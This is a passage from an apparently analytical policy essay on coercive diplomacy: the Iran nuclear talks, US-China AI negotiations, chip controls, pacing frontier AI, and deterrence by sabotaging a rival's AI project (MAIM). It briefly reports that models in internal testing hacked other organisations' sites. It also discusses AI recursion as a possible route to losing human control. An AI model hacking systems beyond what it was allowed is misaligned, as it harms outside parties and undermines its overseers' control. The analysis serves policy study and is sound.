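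At least one of them is likely to be wrong. Iran had power cuts and new protests in November, and Eyre expects Iran to escalate because it can't endure the blockade indefinitely. Trump's remark that he was in no hurry before January may also have made waiting easier for Iran. Democrats take control of Congress that month, so Iran could expect him to have less political freedom by the time he decided.

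George warned that explaining a failure by saying the threat was not credible or potent enough is circular without evidence of how the other side reached its decision. Historians have Soviet records for 1962 but no similar Iranian records for 2026. On present evidence, the broken assurance seems to explain the most, because it accounts for Iran's refusals before and after the war and for the order in which Iran wants things done, although waiting better explains the hardening in the autumn.

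Iran may also have refused less in February than Witkoff's question implied. Davenport thinks Trump had probably decided on war before the Geneva round ended, and that only complete capitulation would have stopped it. If so, Iran's offer, made under threat, was a real move towards the American position but gained Iran nothing.

### What force did win

Force arguably worked better against Iran than the lack of a settlement suggests. The threat of strikes brought Khamenei to the table in 2025. Under pressure from the military build-up, Iran offered to stop enriching for several years and dilute its most dangerous uranium. After two months of blockade, it signed a document that included dilution. Rubio argued in November that more economic pressure could still lead to a balanced agreement.

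The strikes also damaged the programme directly. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2026 that the bombing of June 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. In Schelling's terms, the bombing was brute force because it did not depend on Iran's agreement.

These gains look smaller compared with what came before. The 2015 agreement had capped enrichment at 3.67% without a war, while the offer in Geneva would eventually have allowed 20%. Ships had passed freely through the strait before the fighting, so reopening it would only reverse an effect of the war. Washington also made large concessions in June, moving from a demand for no enrichment at all to a temporary suspension, along with an end to all sanctions and a fund to rebuild Iran.

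The bombing also made what remained of Iran's nuclear programme harder to inspect. Western officials told Reuters that much of the highly enriched uranium was probably buried in a fortified site near Natanz called Pickaxe Mountain. One of them thought Iran now had "every incentive" to build a secret programme to deter further attacks. If that is right, force delayed the programme but made the eventual demand harder to meet and to verify.

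### Does Washington neglect negotiation?

In *Negotiating an Age of Conquest*, a Carnegie report published in July, Brewer (2026) blames American officials' broader habit, since the Cold War, of assuming that overwhelming power produces political results almost by itself. Brewer's example is Trump's statement on 8 June that the United States had "all the cards" because it had defeated Iran militarily, when it still could not get the terms it wanted.

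Brewer contrasts this with the end of the American War of Independence. The American victory at Yorktown in 1781 did not bring British recognition of the new country. Talks stalled over boundaries in 1782, until American and British negotiators met directly in secret and looked for shared long-term interests. Britain gave up a great deal of territory and got terms that allowed profitable trade. Brewer wants the US government to negotiate earlier and more willingly, to train specialists and test strategies in advance, and to seek deals the other side also has reason to keep. Brewer accepts that a government must sometimes refuse to negotiate, and that it should keep improving its alternatives to a deal while it talks.

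The Geneva talks provide some evidence that poor preparation by the American team contributed to the failure. Witkoff treated fuel stored at a research reactor in Tehran as evidence of a hidden weapons effort, although international inspectors had listed it in their reports. He offered free fuel without explaining how Iran could count on receiving it. The negotiators apparently did not discuss in detail how inspectors would verify a deal. A better-prepared team might have learned whether Iran would settle for much less than its opening offer.

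But better negotiators could have done little if the president had already chosen war, and Brewer's argument applies more to his decision than to their work. It also differs from Kissinger's old complaint that Washington kept force and diplomacy apart, since in 2025 and 2026 Washington used them together almost constantly. Kennedy gave Khrushchev reason to believe that a concession in negotiations would stop American forces, but Trump did not give Iran the same assurance.

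## Should a state keep, widen or pause its AI lead while it negotiates?

In 2026 the United States was also negotiating with China about the risks of frontier AI, the most capable models available at a given time. By most estimates, American companies had an AI lead of six months to a year, meaning a rival would need that long to match their current models. People in Washington argue about that lead much as Kissinger argued about armies. The United States could try to hold the lead steady during talks, widen it first to get better terms, or pause development in the hope that China would do the same.

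### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Under President Biden, the United States and China held one official dialogue on AI, in Switzerland in 2024. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about American restrictions on AI chips. This is one side's account, since McGuire led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council before joining the Council on Foreign Relations. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

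Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, first in Beijing in May. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that U.S. and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September, while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public. Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would tell the other.

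On 16 November, the US Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to chips. It took effect three days later, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for the third summit. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

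At that meeting, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to extend their trade truce, which was due to expire in January, and to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. The Chinese foreign ministry was more cautious. It mentioned preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but not limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump also promised "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

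The deadlines Washington set in early December were for American companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six firms, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire outside model-safety auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

The agreements with China therefore commit the two governments to keep talking, to have a way of warning each other, and possibly to a principle about military decisions, but none limits what either country may build.

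### What each side can withhold

America's main leverage is over computing power. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much of it as American firms in 2026. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia alone in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Washington and its allies also restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips, and American companies can refuse to sell access to their best models.

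China has leverage of its own. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes that China has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium, and that it can generate electricity and build data centres faster than the United States. Rare earths and other critical minerals were among the subjects of the September summit. In October, AsiaOne reported, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. These probably matter less to Washington than the minerals, because American models are ahead.

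Taiwan makes nearly all of the world's most sophisticated chips. Ferguson thinks China might claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to fight. He infers this from Xi's interests and offers no evidence of a Chinese plan. But such a move would threaten the chip supply behind the American computing advantage, so China's position isn't as weak as the production figures suggest.

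### How long is the lead?

Published estimates of the US lead over China range from a few months to two years, partly because they measure different things. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. According to the article, Chinese labs save effort by training on the outputs of American models (distillation), copying efficiency gains that American labs have already proved, and reading published research. They also sometimes benefit from espionage.

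Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American labs were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Ferguson reports that Anthropic expected others to match Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, within 6 to 18 months.

| Source | Months | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
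| ChinaTalk | 6–7 | China's present lag |
| McGuire | 8 | China's lag before the May summit |
| Amodei | 6–12 | The usual upper limit of the American lead |
| Anthropic, on Mythos | 6–18 | Time for others to match one model |
| ChinaTalk | 13–14 | China's lag if it could not follow American work |
| Anthropic | 12–24 | A lead that tighter policy might secure |
| McGuire | 18–24 | A lead that much tighter chip controls might produce |

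The first three rows describe the present lead, and they agree fairly well. The last three are forecasts of what would happen under other conditions. Anthropic and McGuire were both arguing for tighter controls when they made their forecasts, and Anthropic also competes with the Chinese labs.

### Where the comparison with troops fails

A state has to keep developing AI to keep its lead, whereas it can keep 50,000 soldiers in place without adding more. If American labs stopped and Chinese labs kept their pace, an eight-month lead would be gone in eight months.

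The next table extends this. A pace of 1 means progress at today's speed, and the two countries start eight months apart.

| American pace | Chinese pace | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 months |
| 0 | 0.5 | 16 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16 months |
| 0.75 | 1 | 32 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Never |

The second row matters if ChinaTalk is right about how much Chinese labs depend on American ones. Chinese labs would have less to copy during an American pause, so they would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk applies the same reasoning to release dates. If Chinese labs gain about six months by following American work, and American labs hold back each model for an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the two sides' best models might then hardly change. This reasoning would not hold if Chinese spies were stealing the models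 before release.

Months are also a poor unit for measuring power. McGuire writes that the hacking ability of AI models doubles every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead is two doublings, which makes the leader four times as capable at hacking. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would be four doublings, or sixteen times the capability. A Chinese negotiator could therefore be in a much worse position even though the lead in months had not changed. If both countries slowed to half speed, as in the last row of the table, the lead would grow from eight months to sixteen, although neither side had gained an advantage.

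Computing capacity is more like an army because it consists of physical objects that take time to build and that officials can count. The November rule, for example, sets a numerical limit, and exporters can check a data centre's customer records against it. Freezing models' abilities would first require inspectors to measure them, including in unreleased models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls the simpler ways of setting a pace imperfect proxies for risk. It favours a limit on the risk itself, judged by outside assessors, but acknowledges that this would take longer to prepare and might be hard to do well.

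A freeze on computing capacity would slow the race but not stop it, because labs could still progress through better methods. It might also set the leader back less than expected. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes four times as much, a lab that gave up half its chips would fall back by only half a step.

Keeping an army abroad can signal resolve because the government has to pay for it every month. American companies, by contrast, would keep building better models even without talks, because customers pay for them. Beijing can therefore learn very little from continued building about what Washington would endure to get its way. A pause would be a more informative signal because it would cost those companies revenue, but it would show restraint rather than resolve.

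The most important difference between building frontier models and stationing troops near a border is that the models may themselves create the danger the two governments are discussing, while troops very rarely attack without orders. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were testing internally had hacked other organisations' sites, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Both companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards.

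In the basic bargaining case, where each side would lose 0.1 of the prize by going to war, A can expect between 0.5 and 0.7 of it. If continued building raises each side's loss from having no deal to 0.2, the range widens to between 0.4 and 0.8. Both sides then prefer more of the possible settlements to carrying on, but A has gained no advantage over B. An American threat to keep racing is partly a threat to harm Americans, and Beijing can see that. The wider range helps only if both governments believe in the danger, and in September 2026 it was not obvious that either fully did.

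### Widening the lead first

McGuire wants talks that cover only safety, together with a "maximum pressure" campaign to close the loopholes in chip controls. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. China will not accept real limits on its AI while it thinks it can catch up.
2. If it did sign something now, nobody could verify the agreement and China would probably break it.
3. Much tighter controls could stretch the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.
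4. China would then fear American models enough to want limits on them. It would also keep its promises, because better American models could detect cheating and make reprisals possible.

This plan would be useful even if the talks fail, since the United States would still have its lead. Anthropic's paper adds that in a close race, companies on both sides feel pressure to skip safety tests, and governments become reluctant to regulate. A company two years ahead has time to be more careful.

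This strategy has a serious problem as a way of getting concessions, because McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the talks. The value of a threat depends on the difference between what the target expects if it refuses and what it expects if it complies. If China expects a 90% chance of continued controls either way, that difference is zero. The controls are then closer to what Schelling calls brute force than to coercion, because they give China no reason to concede, however much they hurt.

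McGuire would eventually offer China limits on American models, but he expects the United States to make that offer when it is two years ahead and needs a deal least. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Judging by the policies, Qian writes, the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If so, China has little reason to believe that the pressure would ever lead to an offer.

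A plan to widen the lead also gives China reason to expect that its position will soon get worse. This is Powell's commitment problem, in which a side that expects to lose ground may prefer to fight now. China could do so without going to war. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that the further behind China thinks it is, the more reason it has to sabotage American projects. The American atomic monopoly did not lead to such an attack but, as Kissinger complained, it won few concessions.

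### Keeping the controls for a treaty

Others would keep the controls at their present strength and lift them only as part of a signed agreement. They usually compare this to arms control, where a state dismantles its weapons only once a treaty is in place. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, so much of the diplomatic damage is already done. Lifting the controls now would give up the advantage they have gained without restoring all the lost trust.

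Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, come closest to this position. They argue that China will not accept an agreement that permanently keeps it in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual deal. Their subtitle describes the exchange as trading throttling for pacing. Unlike McGuire's plan, this gives China something to gain by complying. If a deal would cut the chance of continued controls from 90% to 40%, China should be willing to make concessions worth up to half the harm the controls do to it.

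The critics' best reply is that the United States already has plenty of leverage, but the two governments lack trust in each other. Controls that stay in place for years keep reducing that trust. They may also lose their value as leverage, because a country that can't buy chips will try to make them. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes this as an old dispute, in which one side wants to keep American technology at home and the other warns that overly strict controls encourage competing, possibly better, technologies.

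Such a deal would also be hard to carry out in stages. Chips that China has bought will work for years and Washington couldn't easily take them back, whereas a lab could within days abandon a promise to train more slowly. Rented computing power might be better to trade, since the owner of a data centre can switch it off if the deal breaks down. The November rule requires licences for much of that rental business, so the administration could use access to it as leverage.

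An agreement that satisfied Goldstein and Salib's condition about second place might require the United States to accept losing its lead, at least in the most dangerous kinds of model. If both countries agreed never to train models above a certain level, American labs would reach that level first and Chinese labs would then catch up.

### Waiting for parity

*Before parity* draws the opposite conclusion from the same history of arms control. If China follows the Soviet example, it argues, "a credible conversation on governance and control" will have to wait until Beijing has comparable models. Until then the United States should neither exploit its advantage nor cooperate too early. The article suggests smaller steps, such as mutual promises not to attack civilian infrastructure, and a pause for defenders to catch up whenever one country's new model crosses an agreed threshold. Washington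 might also let Anthropic's engineers use Mythos to test software for selected Chinese firms.

The Cold War record only partly supports this. Ferguson agrees that the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits on their weapons until they had caught up. But McGuire points out that the hotline agreement and the partial test ban came in 1963, nine months after the Cuban crisis, when the Soviet Union was still well behind. Agreements about communication and specific dangerous activities came first, and limits on the main arsenals came later. The 2026 talks have followed the same order so far.

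A weaker side doesn't need parity to prefer a deal, because a bargaining range exists even when the odds are lopsided. It has reason to wait if it expects to do better later, so McGuire is right to concentrate on whether China thinks it is catching up.

Waiting for parity is also risky. Both countries would be building more dangerous models in the meantime, and once they reached parity, both might be afraid to slow down. No one would know when that had happened, either, since Qian finds that Americans keep describing China as about to catch up even though benchmarks consistently show it behind.

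### Slowing down first

A fourth group wants immediate restraint, though its members disagree about how much. Ferguson thinks the United States should seek détente because China is behind. Beijing has reason to fear an American cyberattack on its weaker systems, and might act over Taiwan before its position gets worse. An American promise of restraint would therefore be valuable to China now, and the United States could ask for something in return.

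The Center for American Progress urged both governments to discuss pacing, a deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development, in their September talks. It argues that this requires no mutual trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and it may think that the most likely source of an uncontrollable model is an American company rushing to beat its competitors. If so, China has an interest in American safety rules whatever it thinks of Washington's motives.

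The governments delivered roughly two of the five results the think tank had proposed for September: the incident channel and a schedule for further talks. They did not publicly define the kind of security threat that should trigger a slowdown, commit to publishing research on controlling AI, or issue a joint statement on pacing. Bessent had already dismissed a pause on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

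In a post that many people read as China's conditions for the talks, the state broadcaster CCTV called for the governments to separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and for Washington to first show that its rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States had mostly met the second condition. It had applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which took them off the market for weeks, and had got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of another. But the administration kept its licensing framework secret, which left a rival with little evidence that the rules bind American companies. The outside audits agreed in December come closer to what CCTV asked for, though they are voluntary.

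Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that Washington is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so a slowdown by one country can't be enough.

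By the arithmetic above, a three-month pause would use up at most three months of an eight-month lead, and probably less if Chinese labs had fewer new models to copy. So it seems the United States could take a short pause with a fixed end and still be ahead. An open-ended pause would give China a reason to stall, as American troop withdrawals gave North Vietnam. China might also keep developing AI during a pause, just as the United States kept testing nuclear weapons during Gorbachev's test moratorium.

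Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a pause but wants Congress to slow the labs down. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, summarises the plan's five rules:

- Companies would assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
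- Evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as staff.
- A more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors.
- The government could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safeguards.

Anthropic has taken smaller steps of its own. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and it plans to wait 14 days before letting new frontier models work on future ones.

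Amodei would also keep chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and end its remote access to data centres, so that American companies have room to be careful. He wrote in his September essay, in a passage that Qian quotes, that this room is limited, because if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. A 90-day wait for each new generation of models could use up much of a 6-to-12-month lead within a year or two, unless the chip controls or the loss of American models to copy also slowed China.

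This plan is designed to work without China's cooperation, and it offers China little. Beijing called the September version a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The slowdown alone might have reassured Chinese officials, but Amodei paired it with measures to hold back Chinese companies. Yoder's work on reassurance would predict Beijing's reaction, because a country trying to lock in its lead could adopt the same policy.

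A modest domestic slowdown still seems the easiest of these options to defend. It reduces the danger from American models whether or not China responds, it partly meets a condition that China appears to have set, and by ChinaTalk's estimates the United States would keep its lead. However, it gives Washington little leverage, since China benefits without conceding anything.

### What the chip controls have bought so far

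Four years of export controls have produced no clear Chinese concession on AI safety. The 2024 promise about nuclear weapons did not constrain AI development, and McGuire doubts that it is a template for anything that would. China had long wanted the dialogue announced in September, so it hardly counts as a concession. The understanding at Shenzhen might be one, but the Chinese account leaves out the military part, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

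The controls may still have helped bring China into talks. Chinese diplomats used the 2024 meeting to complain about them, which suggests that the controls give Beijing a reason to talk. Xi also went ahead with the Shenzhen agreements on the day the new rule took effect, which is some evidence against the view that pressure ruins cooperation. But China gave up little in those agreements, and it had its own reasons to protect the trade truce.

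The controls have done better at slowing China down, which does not require China to agree to anything. According to Anthropic, Chinese executives told interviewers that a shortage of computing power was holding them back, and one described the effect of getting American chips as "huge, really huge". Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and distillation slowed Chinese progress within weeks.

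Washington may have little to offer. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip China may buy with a licence, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Bessent as saying on 20 November that there had been few orders because the Chinese were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were many years behind. If Beijing has decided to do without the H200, permission to buy more would be a weak concession, and Washington would have to offer better chips or more remote access.

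Bessent led the American side in the AI talks, and the Commerce Department's announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits his Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule. The talks therefore did not have the problem Kissinger complained of, that the people who positioned American forces and the people who negotiated worked separately. Yet Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and there is no public sign that he offered to relax the rule in return for anything on safety. On the same day, Trump said he would be fine with selling China no chips at all. If Xi believed him, China had little reason to make concessions in the hope of getting chips.

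## Would threats against a rival's AI project help or wreck negotiations?

Chip controls slow a rival's AI work by limiting what it can buy. A government could also threaten to disable the work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect great powers to make this threat against any rival that seems close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a model's training to physical attacks on data centres.

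Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety later replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. They call this the most plausible way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one, and also a plausible way for everyone to lose control of the result.

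The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for that case. If π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage if it fails and *I* the up-front cost, striking first pays only when victory is worth at least

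(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, victory must be worth 102 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of working, and 910 to justify one with a 10% chance. Forces that can survive an attack therefore discourage one. But a state that loses a race to superintelligence may have no way to hit back, so it has to act before its rival finishes. MAIM relies on striking first, which the nuclear standoff discouraged. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

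### The argument in three steps

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reconstructs the argument with the United States in the lead:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If it expects this, China will sabotage American AI development.
3. If it does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

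The argument is supposed to support both a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that people should try to get both countries to advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage, because that is the safest course. Someone could accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation, for example because the standoff might end in nuclear war.

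Delaney gives the premises probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, which multiply to about 25%. He counts the second premise as true only if attacks delay American development by at least six months, so the chance of such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and 25% is the chance that the delay happens and Washington gives in. Neither figure includes the threat's best outcome, in which Washington expects sabotage and never races.

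### Would superintelligence undo nuclear deterrence?

China has nuclear weapons, so even a far stronger United States might not be able to overthrow its government. The first premise depends on whether superintelligence would change that.

James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why rivals usually have something to gain from a settlement, doubts that AI would let one state overcome another's nuclear deterrent. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that the danger is too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks. An attacker would have to disable practically all of the other side's weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, without a test of the whole operation. The United States has a far larger economy than North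 Korea and thousands more warheads, but it still can't safely invade.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar case in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Submarines are very hard to find, and one that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads. According to interviewer Rodriguez's summary, even a 95% effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged. If a strike destroyed 95% of 600 warheads, for instance, 30 would remain.

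Both arguments assume that the threatened state has time to respond with decoys, better-protected communications and new ways of delivering its weapons, but it may not. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Lalwani accepts that very fast AI progress could change the calculation.

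In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a leading state could overcome nuclear deterrence by the mid-2030s because AI would make military hardware about ten times cheaper. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, which favours the attacker. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage.

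But that is a hundredfold cut, and a tenfold cut would only make the two costs equal. Pimpale's figures for two rocket companies suggest that even a tenfold cut is ambitious. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of the companies' spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts, which Pimpale also expects. But a much richer state might not need defence to be cheaper than attack if it could outspend its rival.

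Fearon's view seems stronger for the next several years, unless AI progress is very fast. But the first premise is about what China will fear, and governments can act on mistaken fears. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. If Beijing came to fear for its deterrent, Washington would struggle to reassure it, because Washington would say China's weapons were safe whether or not they were.

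### Could China tell when to act?

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals can see enough of each other's AI projects, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that give off a lot of heat, and security at most labs is lax. But the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House collection, explains that rivals can know where the chips are without knowing who controls them or what they are doing. A recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could run on the same chips as ordinary research.

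Suppose China thinks there is a 10% chance that an American lab has started a recursion. Its spies then report a sign that would appear 80% of the time if the lab had started one and 20% of the time if it hadn't. The probability rises only to 31%, so if China attacked on that evidence, it would be wrong more than two times in three.

A recursion may also have no clear beginning. Rendall and colleagues suggest its early stages have arguably arrived, because AI agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering. A lab could hand a little more of its research to AI every month without ever crossing an obvious line. Delaney compares this to slicing a salami.

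Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. This comparison seems weak, because everyone would notice if the grid failed and only Washington's response would be in doubt, whereas the two governments might disagree about whether a recursion had happened at all.

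The speed of AI progress also matters. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Delaney notes that if progress is very slow, the leader may never gain an overwhelming advantage, so rivals would have no reason to attack.

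### Which threats are believable?

A lagging state has to weigh the danger a threat would remove against the risk of starting a war. Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States will come to dominate it, and would lose 100 if that happened and 200 in a war.

- A cyberattack that halves the danger saves China 10. If it carries a 2% risk of war, it costs 4, so it is worth making.
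- A missile strike with a 50% risk of war costs 100, but it can't save more than 20. Even if China thought domination was 90% likely, the strike would not be worth it.

On these numbers, a government could credibly threaten minor sabotage but not a major attack. Other numbers would change which threats are credible, but threats of the most destructive attacks will generally be the least credible. In an earlier critique, Michael Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. They add that a government might take the risk, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if its rival's AI were evidently improving itself very fast.

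The believable threats also achieve the least. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence could plausibly slow AI progress but not permanently halt it. A delay would be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, who want to give governments some years to build something more stable. They also expect small acts of sabotage to show that larger ones may follow. Delaney thinks such sabotage could convince Washington that China was serious, despite China's record of "final warnings" that came to little.

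Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. Anonymous sabotage can still delay a project, but it doesn't work as a bargaining tool. If Washington blames a fault in its own software, it learns nothing about Beijing's resolve and won't offer anything to make the sabotage stop.

### Asking a lab to stop

It is easier to deter a lab from starting a recursion than to compel it to stop one. Because it is hard to tell when a recursion has begun, a threat meant as deterrence may turn into compellence before anyone notices. By the time Beijing is sure that a recursion is under way, an American company will have invested heavily in it and Washington may be counting on the result.

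Mazarr and his colleagues raised a more basic problem: a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100 to the United States, losing the project leaves it with nothing, and sabotage would work 60% of the time. Carrying on is worth 40 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the threat fails. For the threat to work, an attack that destroyed the project would also have to do more than 67 worth of other damage, and a threat that large is much harder to believe.

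An offer could change the result more safely. If China promised to slow down as well, and the United States valued a joint slowdown at 50, the United States would do better to stop. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI too. But the United States would also need assurance that China wouldn't cheat or keep up the sabotage. If it saw a 30% chance of losing everything anyway for either reason, the offer would be worth only 35 and the United States would continue its project.

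### Inspection or hiding?

Governments will not let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres out of goodwill. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fear of sabotage would give them a reason, since a state that can prove it isn't running a recursion is less likely to be attacked. They suggest that AI-assisted inspections and chips that report their location could gradually replace spying and sabotage. They also think wary rivals would reject a purely voluntary halt, because nobody could detect and stop a violation.

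The same fear could lead a state to hide its project. Delaney mentions hardened underground sites and training spread across many places. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that large data centres are difficult to bury and that protecting them would take time and money away from research. They also say that a state that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate would confirm that it was belligerent. But a state that only feared attack might also harden its projects, so hardening alone would be poor evidence of aggression. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only missile threats would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

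MAIM also works better if labs stay somewhat exposed. Delaney writes that one policy its supporters might want is not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity. But Brundage writes that keeping the most capable models away from thieves is one of the few things Washington and Beijing could agree on. A lab that Chinese intelligence can enter is probably open to some criminals too.

The bombing of June 2025 made Iran's nuclear programme harder to inspect, so Iran is now a weaker example for the argument that sabotage leads to inspection. Sabotaging AI projects might also make them harder to inspect. The cases differ, though, because the United States and China could each sabotage the other's projects, so each would have something to offer in negotiations.

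The threats could also end talks by starting a war. Mazarr repeats the earlier critique's warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. A state close to superintelligence would have reason to hurry, since success might let it block any attack, and its rival would have reason to strike early. Brundage adds that the superpowers had years to develop the ideas and contacts that steadied the Cold War, while the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

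Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates these dangers, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce them. They are right that the fear would exist without a doctrine, but a declared policy of sabotage could add to it by giving each side more reason to treat an ordinary data-centre failure as an attack.

A threat would probably do the most good after the two governments had agreed on a limit and a way to check it. Each would then know what the other demanded and could show that it had complied. Before then, a threatened lab would have more reason to hide its work than to open it to inspectors.

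### Promises instead of threats

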